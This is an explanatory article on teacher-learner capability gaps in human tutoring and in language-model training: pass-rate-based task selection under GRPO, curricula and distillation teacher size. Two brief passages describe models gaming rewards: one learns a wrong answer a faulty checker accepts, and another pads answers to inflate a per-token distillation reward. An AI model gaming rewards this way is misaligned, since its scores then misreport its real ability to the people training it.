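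On a test the next day, pupils who had attempted the problem first were better at explaining the formula and adapting it to new problems, and no worse at calculating with it. The experiment used whole classes, so differences between the classes may have contributed. In *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, Sinha and Kapur (2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies and also found an advantage for attempting problems first. Kapur and Roll give the average effect on understanding and transfer as d = 0.36, and up to 0.58 in studies that followed the design principles closely. The benefit was smaller for younger pupils, and the method was no better than ordinary teaching for routine calculation. Kapur helped to develop the method and co-wrote both reviews, and deciding which studies followed his principles involves some judgement.

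No group solved the football problem, so the signal gap, measured by pass rate, was as wide as it could be. But the pass rate doesn't count partial progress. Kapur and Roll recommend problems on which pupils can make gradual progress and judge intuitively whether a solution makes sense. For example, a pupil might notice that a formula ranks an obviously erratic striker as the most consistent. Someone who knew the answer then taught the pupils, so the experiments support letting pupils fail before such teaching, not leaving them to learn from failure alone.

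### How far ahead should the teacher be?

These studies varied the task, the help or the order of teaching, but did not set out to vary how much more the teacher knew than the pupils. In the 1976 study the same adult tutored all the children, and in the Singapore study the same teacher taught both sets of pupils. The Dutch programme trained teachers in how to give help and did not aim to make them better at the subject. So where the results favour a smaller step, they favour a smaller signal gap, usually with a teacher who is still far ahead of the class.

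Near-peer tutoring, in which the tutor is only slightly ahead of the pupil, comes closer to testing the ability gap. Wood describes six-year-olds who worked in pairs to decide whether they had enough money to buy something. One child in each pair knew how to "count on" from a ten-pence coin (ten, eleven, twelve), while the other was close to understanding this. In one pair, a boy counted the coin as one. The girl explained that it was worth ten and showed him how to continue, and the next day he could do it on his own.

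Most of the other children were much less skilled at helping. Some knew the task well but could not fit their help to what their partner was doing. Wood does not report a matching group with adult tutors, so we can't tell from this example whether it helped that the girl was only slightly ahead. Simply Psychology notes that peers may be worse than adults at judging what a partner understands.

Wood argues that a good tutor must also know how learners go wrong, and that this knowledge takes long practical experience. He and his colleague Heather Wood had watched more than 600 children attempt the block task he designed, yet new children still surprised him. A chess grandmaster may also know little about the mistakes beginners make. If near-peers turn out to be better tutors in some settings, it may be because they remember those mistakes. In that case, a far more capable teacher who learned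 about them could do just as well.

A related question is whether pupils learn more from flawed performances than from flawless ones. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025) combined 177 results from 42 papers on examples that contain errors. In this meta-analysis, learners gained more from such examples when they also received explanations of the errors or prompts to explain them. Explaining an error requires knowing what is wrong with it, so the finding gives no reason to prefer a teacher who makes the same mistakes without noticing.

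### Which reasons apply to models?

Researchers who train AI models have borrowed Vygotsky's term, but some reasons for giving pupils small steps are specific to people. One is that a person's working memory can hold only a little information at once. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that advanced pupils can group familiar information into larger units, while beginners may resort to trial and error, which places heavy demands on memory. A language model can process many pages of worked solutions at once, so limited working memory is a weaker reason to keep its lessons simple.

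Motivation is another reason for such help that may not carry over to models. Hendrick notes that three of the tutor's six functions in the 1976 study concerned motivation. Learning and the Brain suggests that extra support may make beginners feel more competent but leave advanced pupils feeling less independent. Wood observes that people doing intense intellectual work at the limit of their ability tire after about twenty minutes. A training program can give a model exercises for weeks, and the model will not stop working on them if they are too easy or too hard.

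Teachers also depend on pupils to show when they need help. Wood built a computer tutor for algebra that gave contingent help only when a pupil asked for it. Pupils who knew less at the start were less likely to ask for help after a mistake, and some made as many as 30 unsuccessful attempts in a row. Developers don't have to wait for a model to ask, because they can measure its pass rate on each exercise.

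Wood's argument about feedback is more likely to apply to models. He says that pupils who face too many uncertainties at once can't tell what the feedback refers to. A model that receives a single score for a page of working has a similar problem. Productive failure may be harder to reproduce with models. The pupils in Singapore could learn from a wrong formula by seeing where it failed, but a single score doesn't show a model where its working went wrong.

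## Why do models learn most from tasks they sometimes solve?

When a model trains on mathematics or programming problems, the grader is often a program that compares the final answer with an answer key, or runs the code against a set of tests, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Training favours whatever the successful attempts at a problem did differently from the failed ones, so it needs some of each on the same problem.

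Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method of this kind, explicitly compares a group of the model's answers to one question. Each answer gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training reinforces answers with a positive advantage and discourages those with a negative one. If two out of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

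If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Such a question contributes nothing to the update, as *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) points out, and the computing time used to generate the answers is wasted.

### Why the best pass rate is one half

The variance of the rewards measures how much there is to compare. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average reward is p. A success is 1 − p above that average and a failure is p below it, so the average squared distance is

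$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p).$$

This equals ¼ − (p − ½)², which is largest at p = ½ and zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

At a pass rate of p, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. At a pass rate of 0.5 this is about 99%, so almost every group is useful. At 0.05 it is 34%. At 0.01 it is 8%, so a model would learn nothing from about 92% of groups.

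Even a mixed group can mislead. If one attempt in 24 succeeds, it may have succeeded by luck, and training will reinforce everything else in that answer too. Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, measured this problem with a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the squared size of the average update with how much updates vary from one sample of attempts to another. They proved that for N attempts at a task with a pass rate below ¼ or above ¾, the ratio is at most

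$$4N\,p(1-p).$$

With 24 attempts and a pass rate of 0.01, the ratio is below 1. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee that an update will improve the model contains the factor 1 − 1/ratio, which is then negative, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. More attempts raise the limit but also require more computing. They conclude that for a very hard task, the maximum value of a unit of computing is roughly proportional to p.

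Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how quickly the pass rate itself rises under GRPO. When the checker makes no mistakes, their equation is

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2},$$

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The power of 3/2 has three sources. The push toward success is proportional to p(1 − p). A given push also moves a probability most when it is near the middle, which contributes another p(1 − p). Dividing by the standard deviation, which is the square root of p(1 − p), then takes away half a power. A method that skipped this division would have a power of 2 instead, but progress would still be fastest at one half.

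| Pass rate | Variance, as a share of its peak | Chance of mixed results in eight attempts | Progress per step, as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 90% | 65% |
| 0.10 | 36% | 57% | 22% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 34% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 8% | 0.8% |

According to the equation, progress on a hard task is slow at first. Raising the pass rate from 1% to 10% takes about 2.7 times as many steps as raising it from 10% to 50%, and a pass rate of exactly zero never rises. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can strengthen ways of solving a problem that the model already sometimes uses, but can't reliably create new ones. Their equation treats each task in isolation, though, and training on one task can raise the pass rate on another.

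### How much does choosing tasks by pass rate help?

Many training sets are badly matched to the models that train on them. Zhang and colleagues found that models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters had pass rates near zero on most of the roughly 17,000 mathematics problems in one set. Generating answers also took more than two-thirds of the training time.

A method called SPEED has the model try each problem four times. It drops the problem if all four attempts get the same result, and otherwise has the model try it 20 more times. On average, SPEED reached a fixed accuracy on several tests 3.3 times as fast as standard methods that made 24 attempts at every problem. In the best case it took 1.6 hours instead of 9.7, and in the worst, 15.1 instead of 17.1. It was still about three times as fast as a standard method that also discarded problems whose attempts all got the same result,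 but only after making all 24. A notice dated September 2025 says that an issue with the SPEED paper is under investigation, so these figures are provisional.

Other groups have also found gains, including in final accuracy. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2026) proved that the expected improvement from an update has a lower bound that grows with the variance of success. Keeping only problems with intermediate pass rates, for example between 0.25 and 0.75, raised accuracy by up to 12% in less than half the training steps of ordinary GRPO. In *CurES*, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report average gains across eight mathematics tests of 3.3 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter model.

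Measuring a pass rate requires the model to attempt each problem, and the result goes out of date as the model improves. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) therefore separates methods that test the model on each candidate problem from methods that predict how it would do. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) takes the predictive approach and estimates how mixed the model's results would be on questions it has never tried.

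The problems a model solves about half the time are not always the most useful ones. *Actor-Curator* (2026) trains a second model to pick problems according to how much they improve the learner. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, learners trained this way scored 62%, compared with 45% for randomly chosen problems and less than 59% for a method that aims for a 50% pass rate. On MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, random choice did best, at 83% against 81%. One likely reason pass rate is an imperfect guide is that p(1 − p) measures how much feedback a problem provides, but not whether the lesson carries over to other problems. For example, a trick question that a model gets right half the time could have the highest possible variance without teaching it anything that helps with other problems.

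Developers also use adaptive difficulty to train models they release. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Zyphra trained its reasoning model on 400 kinds of task whose difficulty changed as the model improved. This training was one of four stages of reinforcement learning, so the model's test results don't show how much it contributed.

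The same loss of signal can occur on tasks without a right answer, where another model scores the responses. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow complicated instructions, with an 8-billion-parameter model as its tutor. Before each pass through the data, the tutor compared two of the learner's responses to each prompt. If it rated neither response better, it added a requirement to the prompt. The learner's average score rose from 49.1 to 52.0, compared with 50.5 when the prompts stayed fixed. Adding requirements to every prompt, or to prompts chosen at random, helped less, so the benefit did not come just from making the prompts harder.

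### Why does the 85% rule give a different answer?

In *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019) also looked for the success rate at which learning is fastest, and found it was about 85%. Their learner chooses between two options, such as whether a cloud of moving dots is drifting left or right. The strength of the evidence, Δ, is large when most of the dots move together. The learner perceives Δ plus random noise, and makes a mistake when the noise is large enough to reverse the apparent direction. Its precision, β, is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and learning means raising β.

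If the noise follows a bell curve, the error rate is F(−βΔ), where F is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Raising β slightly reduces the error rate in proportion to

$$\Delta\,\varphi(\beta\Delta),$$

where φ is the height of the bell curve. When the evidence is very weak, Δ is close to zero and sharper perception makes little difference, because there is almost nothing to perceive. When the evidence is very strong, φ is close to zero, because the learner is already nearly always right. To find the best difficulty in between, set the derivative with respect to Δ to zero:

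$$\varphi(\beta\Delta)\,(1-\beta^2\Delta^2)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta\Delta=1.$$

The error rate at that point is F(−1), or 15.87%, which means the learner is right about 84% of the time. As β rises, the best Δ falls, so the tasks should become harder while the success rate stays the same. The best success rate depends on the noise, and Wilson and colleagues calculated 82% and 75% for two noise distributions that produce more extreme errors.

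This optimum differs from one half mainly because the scale of difficulty is different. In a choice between two options, a learner that guesses is right half the time, so a 50% success rate means the task is as hard as possible. On an open-ended mathematics problem, guessing almost never works, so a 50% success rate means the task is moderately hard. Wilson and colleagues also assume that skill multiplies the strength of the evidence, which raises the optimum. If the chance of success is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and x is skill minus difficulty, a small gain in skill helps most at a success rate of 50%. If x is instead skill times the strength of the evidence, it helps most at about 82%.

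The learning rule is different too. Wilson and colleagues assume that each update follows the slope of the error rate, and in two of their three simulations the learner sees the correct answer after every trial. GRPO gets the direction of its update from differences in the results of several attempts at the same task. At a pass rate of 0.85, all eight attempts in a group succeed about 27% of the time, and those groups provide no learning signal.

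All three simulations supported the rule. In the first, a perceptron, which is a very simple neural network, learned fastest when it got about 16% of its answers wrong, even though it changes only when it makes a mistake. The second used a small network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, or into small and large. The researchers held its training error rate at values between 5% and 30%, and the best rate gave test accuracy about ten percentage points higher than the worst. The third modeled how monkeys learn to judge moving dots. Wilson and colleagues did not test people or animals, and they warn that the best error rate may change when there are more than two options or when the learner trains on many examples at once.

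They also connect the rule to Vygotsky's zone of proximal development. The connection is loose, because their calculation is about which tasks to set and involves no helper.

### Does the order of the tasks matter?

Choosing tasks by pass rate is a recent form of curriculum learning, which means training a model on easier examples before harder ones. Researchers tried versions of this in the 1990s, and the best-known paper on it is probably *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009). The paper proposed that a curriculum could help a model learn faster and reach a better final solution. It compared this to a mathematical technique that solves a simplified version of a problem and then gradually changes it into the real one, which can keep the search from settling early on a poor solution.

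Later evidence was less encouraging. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image-recognition models. They scored every image for difficulty, then started training on part of the data and added the rest over time, with the easiest images first, the hardest first, or in random order. With normal training times, none of the three orders did significantly better than training on all the data from the start. But putting easy images first helped when the researchers cut training from 35,200 steps to 1,760 or fewer, or when some of the labels were wrong.

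This is consistent with the results on pass rates. Image classifiers learn from labels, which give the correct answer however badly the model did, so even hard examples provide a training signal. A model that learns from pass/fail rewards gets nothing from a problem until it solves the problem at least once. The curricula in the study also kept the easy images in the training set as they added harder ones, and never rescored difficulty as the model learned, so they did not keep training near the limit of what the model could do.

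For language models, the evidence on ordering training data is mixed. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) found that models trained on ordered text did better than models trained on the same text shuffled. But *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that ordering affected only a few grammatical skills. One ordering raised accuracy on a type of question by about nine percentage points, while another lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" and "at least" by about 14 points. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), models learned to design neural networks. At three of five stages, the best results from random-order training roughly matched or beat those from a curriculum, but random-order results varied more. After one round of random-order training, none of a model's fifteen designs worked.

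The most direct way to test the effect of task order is to vary it while keeping the total amount of practice at each difficulty level the same. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) did this and found that moving from easy to hard improved results on the hardest problems, while a constant mixture did not produce those gains. Going from hard to easy often made the model worse.

Models can also progress from easy problems to harder ones without a schedule. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in pass/fail training on a mixture of easy and hard problems. At first only the easy problems produce mixed results, so the model learns mainly from those. The skills it gains raise its pass rate on slightly harder problems from almost zero, and those problems begin to produce mixed results too. A model can eventually learn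 a task this way even if it could not have begun to learn from that task alone.

Steady progress depends on having enough intermediate problems. When Huang and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths, the models improved steadily if the lengths increased gradually. With large jumps between lengths, the models went long periods without improving on the longer problems, and then either improved suddenly or never did. The researchers derive the same pattern mathematically, but for a simplified model that can already do each step and only has to learn to combine them. They also prove that training on every intermediate step can teach a model to solve problems too long to learn from pass/fail rewards alone, because the model no longer has to reach a correct final answer by chance.

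### How can help make an impossible task learnable?

A teacher can help a learner solve a problem before the learner has built up skills on easier ones. In *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, Cui and Sachan (2025) applied Vygotsky's idea by testing whether examples in the prompt help a model solve a problem it could not solve alone. Prioritizing problems in this zone when fine-tuning models improved the results.

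Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, built a full training method around the idea. Their students were models with between 0.8 billion and 9 billion parameters, and the teacher had 27 billion. Most of the training questions were about images. Whenever a student answered fewer than half of its attempts at a question correctly, the method could add two rewritten versions of the question:

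- A *Binary Candidate-included Question* adds one correct answer from the teacher and one wrong answer from the student. The prompt says that one is right and one is wrong, but not which.
- A *Negative Candidate-included Question* lists the student's own wrong answers, with a short version of the reasoning behind each, and says that they are all wrong.

The student then writes new answers to the rewritten question and trains on those with the usual pass/fail reward. It never trains directly on the teacher's text, so all the training remains on-policy. The original question goes into a store and comes back later. It leaves the store once the student gets at least half of its attempts right without help. If the store fills up first, the oldest questions are removed.

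A student can learn from the rewritten questions even when its pass rate on the originals is zero. The 2-billion-parameter student's accuracy on questions with the two candidate answers rose from 23% to 56% during training, the range where pass/fail rewards are most informative. Of the questions this student had always failed and later saw again, 28% eventually graduated, compared with 4% when the method repeated the questions without rewriting them.

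Too much help made the task useless for training. When Lee and colleagues showed the student only the correct answer, it started at 88% accuracy on the rewritten questions, but a separate model judged that it had copied 87% of its answers. That student did worse on later tests than one that had received no help. A student shown one right and one wrong answer copied only 14% of the time. It had to work out which answer was right, and that may be why it learned something it could use without help.

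The smallest student gained the most. Its average score on 16 tests of image understanding rose from 41.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.5 for repetition without rewritten questions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a limit to the method. If the teacher can't solve a question either, there is no correct answer to show, and the student gets only the list of its own mistakes. Such questions made up a growing share of the hard ones as the students became more capable.

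### What if the checker makes mistakes?

A pass rate is a good guide to difficulty only if the answers that pass are correct. Rad and colleagues also analysed checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. In their theoretical model, the outcome depends on the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the difference is positive, the checker's mistakes slow learning but don't change where it ends up. If it is negative, the learner gets steadily worse. They confirmed this reversal by adding artificial errors to the scores of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python code.

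Their result covers random errors. A checker that always accepts one kind of wrong answer is more dangerous, because the model can learn to produce that kind. Checker errors can also distort the choice of tasks. If a checker accepts 30% of incorrect solutions, a problem the model can't solve will have a measured pass rate of 30%. The problem will fall within the range that Bae and colleagues kept, yet every reward will go to a wrong answer.

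With a reliable checker, both the mathematics and the measured speed-ups strongly support a signal gap that leaves the learner succeeding about half the time. But p(1 − p) depends only on the learner and the task, so it doesn't directly determine how capable the supervisor should be. A correct answer key has no ability of its own, yet it can supervise a beginner or an expert equally well. When Lee and colleagues replaced the 27-billion-parameter teacher with smaller ones, the students gained less, probably because a weaker teacher could solve fewer of the questions the students needed help with.

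## Can a teacher model be too strong for its student?

In distillation, the training signal comes from another model, so developers have to decide which model to use as the teacher. Researchers have repeatedly found that a more capable teacher can produce a less capable student, a problem they call the capacity gap.

### The capacity gap

Cho and Hariharan reported in 2019 that distillation can fail when the teacher is much larger than the student. As a remedy, Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed a teacher assistant, a mid-sized network that learns from the large one and then teaches the small one. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) cites both papers as evidence that a complex teacher can be a poor match for a limited student.

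*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li et al., 2025) found something similar in language models that write out their reasoning. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), small students did not consistently benefit from long chains of reasoning, and did better when they trained on shorter reasoning from smaller teachers. Either the shorter text or the smaller teachers could explain the result, since the comparison changed both.

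In 2026 Lu and Liu found the same pattern in pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict ordinary text. Huang, Gu and colleagues reproduced it in *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026), using a 0.4-billion-parameter student and five teachers with 0.8 billion to 3.9 billion parameters. They measured the average number of bits the student needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The student scored 0.896 bits per byte without a teacher, 0.871 with either the 1.3-billion- or the 2.0-billion-parameter teacher, and 0.873 with the largest.

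The largest teacher still provided 92% of the improvement that the best ones did. Huang and colleagues ran each condition once, so a difference of 0.002 could be due to chance. Most of the evidence for a capacity gap shows a larger teacher adding nothing over a smaller one, which is a much less serious problem than a teacher leaving the student worse off than it would be with no teacher.

### Four teachers for one student

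Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more dramatic case in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*. Their student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, was a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to predict text but had not yet had post-training, the further training that makes a model good at answering questions. It averaged 4.5% on seven mathematics tests.

The researchers trained this student on-policy with four different teachers. Two were post-trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the other two were the same models after further reinforcement learning with GRPO. The 1.7-billion-parameter GRPO model was better at mathematics than the ordinary 4-billion-parameter one. The two GRPO teachers averaged 50.2% and 65.4% on the seven tests.

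With the ordinary teachers, the student improved quickly on MATH500 but soon plateaued, especially on the harder problems of AIME 2025, a high-school competition. The smaller GRPO teacher produced the best final result after a late surge. The larger GRPO teacher was the strongest of the four but produced the worst final result, and Wang and colleagues write that its student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025 throughout training.

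The results table in the same paper gives much higher figures. The strongest teacher's student scored 9.4% on AIME 2025, or 13.5% when the researchers limited extreme values in the training signal. The smaller GRPO teacher's student scored 10.6% and 13.7%. Averaged over all seven tests, the two students scored 26.7% and 28.1% without that limit. On these figures, the strongest teacher was slightly worse than the smaller one but still useful, since its student beat the same base model trained by GRPO with no teacher, which averaged 22.4%.

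### When the teacher's preferences point the wrong way

Wang and colleagues explain the difference between teachers with a measure they call informativeness. For each of the student's attempts, they take the teacher's log-probability for every token, subtract the student's, and average over the attempt. Call this average d. Informativeness is then

$$\mathcal{I}=\mathbb{E}[\,d \mid \text{correct}\,]-\mathbb{E}[\,d \mid \text{wrong}\,],$$

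the mean for correct attempts minus the mean for wrong ones. Suppose the teacher's log-probabilities are on average 0.3 below the student's on correct attempts and 0.1 below on wrong ones. (They are usually below, because the student wrote the text.) Informativeness is then −0.3 − (−0.1) = −0.2.

On-policy distillation uses the same difference in log-probabilities as its reward for each token. When informativeness is negative, training discourages correct attempts more strongly than wrong ones, and the student can become more like the teacher but worse at the task. A strong teacher could have this effect even if it solves every problem, because it might assign low probability to clumsy but correct working and higher probability to fluent working that contains a mistake.

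Informativeness stayed negative for the strongest teacher. For the smaller GRPO teacher, it started negative and rose above zero around the time of the student's late surge. It stayed near zero for the two ordinary teachers, yet they produced the fastest early gains. A base model may first have to learn things that do little to separate right attempts from wrong ones, such as how to set out a solution. Informativeness may therefore explain later training better than early training.

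The reward also has a weakness that doesn't depend on the size of the gap. It is an average over tokens, so a student can improve it by changing the length of its answer. A wrong solution of 500 tokens with a total score of −50 has an average of −0.1, and adding 1,500 filler tokens on which teacher and student agree brings that average to −0.025. A post-trained student's answers grew until they hit the length limit when it was trained with the strongest teacher. With the smaller GRPO teacher, the base student eventually wrote only a safe opening sentence.

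Wang and colleagues tried two ways to dampen extreme scores. Clipping replaces any score beyond a fixed limit with that limit, while log compression shrinks large scores but keeps their order. Clipping worked better with the strongest teacher, raising its student's average from 26.7% to 28.1%. Compression worked better with the smaller GRPO teacher, raising its student's average from 28.1% to 30.4%. So part of the problem that seemed to come from the teacher being too strong came from how the training method used its probabilities.

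### When the student changes

The ranking of the GRPO teachers changed when Wang and colleagues replaced the base student with a post-trained model of the same size. With clipping, the new student scored 37.5% on AIME 2025 under the 4-billion-parameter teacher and 32.5% under the 1.7-billion-parameter one. They call this a decisive reversal, but the student's scores under the two teachers were within a point of each other on AIME 2024 and 2026, and it did better under the smaller teacher on a fourth competition.

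The smaller teacher scored 32.5% on AIME 2025, so this student had little left to learn from it. The larger teacher scored 57.1%, so its student still had plenty of room to improve. A teacher that suits a student at the start of training may therefore stop being the best choice as the student catches up with it.

Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, compared students of 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters without training either. At points where a student's answer could continue in different ways, they had the student finish the answer many times from each likely next token and recorded how often it was correct. They used these success rates to calculate the update that would most improve the student's chance of answering correctly. They then measured how closely each teacher's update matched the direction of this ideal update, on a scale from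 −1 to 1.

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the best teacher for the smaller student was the student itself after seeing a correct solution, with an alignment of 0.047. Outside teachers with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored between 0.016 and 0.018. For the larger student, the 8-billion-parameter teacher scored highest at 0.053, slightly above the student's best score as its own teacher, 0.050.

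Armandpour and colleagues suggest that the smaller student can't make sense of a much larger model's guidance. But the evidence that the two students have different best teachers is weak. The margins of error on the two leading scores were about 0.03, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the larger student was still its own best teacher. The smaller student also didn't do worse as the outside teachers grew, as it should have if the problem were simply too much ability. On MMLU, the teachers' alignment rose from 0.000 at 4 billion parameters to 0.015 at 14 billion, again well within the margin of error.

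### Teachers that improve with the student

In progressive distillation, the student learns from a weak teacher at first and from stronger ones later. The teachers may be models of increasing size from one family, large models cut down to various degrees, or copies of the final teacher saved at different points in its training.

Panigrahi and colleagues argued in 2024 that learning from copies of the teacher saved during its training gives the student an implicit curriculum. This could help with a puzzle in which 100 switches are set at random and the student has to learn whether an odd number of three particular switches are on, without knowing which three. A perfect teacher always gives the right answer, but no single switch is correlated with that answer, so the student can't identify the three switches one at a time. If a half-trained teacher's answers were slightly correlated with each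 of the three, the student could identify them that way.

In *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) paired a sequence of teachers with a sequence of problems. A smaller teacher wrote solutions to the easier half of the training problems, and a larger one wrote solutions to the harder half. They tested this on mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH), commonsense questions (StrategyQA) and science questions (ARC-Challenge). The student had 3 billion parameters for MATH and 0.5 billion for the other three. Each figure below is a student's average accuracy over three runs.

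| Teachers | Problems | GSM8K | MATH | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller only | Random order | 44.9% | 55.0% | 51.8% | 45.4% |
| Larger only | Random order | 44.6% | 54.6% | 51.4% | 45.5% |
| Smaller, then larger | Random order | 46.0% | 55.0% | 52.6% | 46.3% |
| Smaller, then larger | Easy, then hard | 48.2% | 56.6% | 55.5% | 48.8% |
| Larger, then smaller | Easy, then hard | 45.1% | 55.2% | 52.5% | 46.3% |
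| Smaller, then larger | Hard, then easy | 45.5% | 54.9% | 52.1% | 46.1% |

When the student had a single teacher, the choice of teacher made almost no difference. Changing teachers partway through added at most about a point when the problems were in random order. Giving the easy problems to the smaller teacher and the hard ones to the larger teacher added 1.6 to 3.7 points over the better single teacher. Reversing the order of either the teachers or the problems removed most of that gain.

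Cao and colleagues explain this as a balance between how often the teacher is right and how easily the student can predict its text. They trained the 0.5-billion-parameter student on either the easiest or the hardest fifth of GSM8K's training problems, with teachers of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On the easy problems, all three teachers were fairly accurate, and the middle one produced the best student (44.0%, against 43.2% for the largest). On the hard problems, the largest teacher produced the best student (42.4% against 42.0%). GSM8K's test has 1,319 questions, so these leads are about ten and five questions.

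A developer can also keep one strong teacher throughout and raise the difficulty of its lessons in small steps. In *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a large model write lessons for students less than a tenth of its size. Drawing on Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, they limited the increase in difficulty between stages to 15%, and a student could not advance until it reached 90% of the teacher's score on everything in the current stage. This kept the lessons close to the student's level even though the teacher was far more capable.

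He and colleagues report that their method beat other distillation methods by 19.2% on MATH and 22.3% on HumanEval, a programming test. Besides taking small steps, the method identified each student's knowledge gaps and rewrote abstract explanations in simpler terms, so the small steps may account for only part of the improvement. Still, the results show that a small student can learn well from a far more capable teacher that adapts its lessons.

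### Evidence that stronger teachers help

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, found no upper limit on useful teacher size in the range they tried. Their learner had 7 billion parameters, and its teachers had 1.5, 7, 32 and 72 billion. Larger teachers consistently produced better learners on eight mathematics tests. When the learner could ask one follow-up question about each solution, the 32- and 72-billion-parameter teachers gave useful replies, while the smallest teacher's replies made the learner worse on some tests.

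Each teacher had first trained on the same collection of worked solutions. This probably made their writing more alike, so that they differed mainly in ability. If so, the experiment comes closer than most to testing the ability gap alone. In it, a teacher ten times the student's size did no harm.

The 7-billion-parameter learner was much larger than most of the students in studies that found a capacity gap. Hu and colleagues also paired the 72-billion-parameter instructor with learners of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the smallest learner gained least. Its GSM8K score rose by 3.8% of its starting value when it only read solutions, and by 5.0% when it could ask questions. They did not try a smaller instructor with that learner, so it might have gained more from a smaller one.

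Other experiments, including one by Lee and colleagues, support the same conclusion. When Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary 0.4-billion-parameter student on-policy on mathematics, its MATH500 score rose from 24.4% to 28.2% as they increased the teacher's size from 0.8 billion to 3.9 billion parameters, though the last increase added nothing. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026) studied a looser form of help, in which a coach model advises a 4-billion-parameter learner. Coaches with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters led to similar accuracy.

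Armandpour and colleagues cite evidence that overly capable teachers can hurt, including a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues on scaling laws for distillation (formulas that predict a student's performance). Zhang and colleagues found that the best teacher size grows roughly in proportion to student size. If so, a teacher that is too strong for one student could suit a larger one.

The best ratio of teacher size to student size probably varies by setting. In Huang and colleagues' pretraining experiment, the best teachers were about three to five times the student's size. At that ratio, the best teacher for a 7-billion-parameter student would have roughly 23 to 35 billion parameters, but Hu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student benefited from teachers with up to 72 billion.

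Training time also affects the ranking. Wang and colleagues' best teacher was behind at first, so anyone who had stopped the experiment early would have chosen a weaker one. A teacher that seems too strong after a few hundred steps might overtake the others with more training.

### Size, style or misplaced preferences?

If small students lack the capacity to learn from strong teachers, they should benefit more from large teachers when they can do more computation. Huang and colleagues tested this by feeding their 0.4-billion-parameter student's final internal state for each token into its processing of the next, which added only about 3% to its parameters. On GSM8K, the ordinary student scored between 35.7% and 36.7% whichever teacher it had. The altered student scored 44.0% with the smallest teacher and 47.2% with the largest.

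That result fits the idea of limited capacity, and Huang and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. The altered student was already 8.7 points ahead without a teacher, and it used more computation in training. The number of parameters can't be the whole explanation either, because Wang and colleagues' base and post-trained students were the same size and did best with different teachers. (The post-trained student was also far more capable, so the ability gap and the difference in style both shrank.)

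A mismatch in style is another possible cause. A strong teacher may write in ways the student rarely does, which makes its text hard to imitate. But a stronger teacher's text isn't always less familiar to the student. On the hardest GSM8K problems, Cao and colleagues' student predicted the 7-billion-parameter teacher's text more easily than that of either smaller teacher.

In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that some kinds of mismatch help. They trained two students on-policy, each with five teachers, and measured the gain in average accuracy on six mathematics competitions. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

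| Student | Teacher | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Nemotron-1.5B | 11.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | 8.1 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.5 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Light-R1-7B | 0.7 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | 15.3 |
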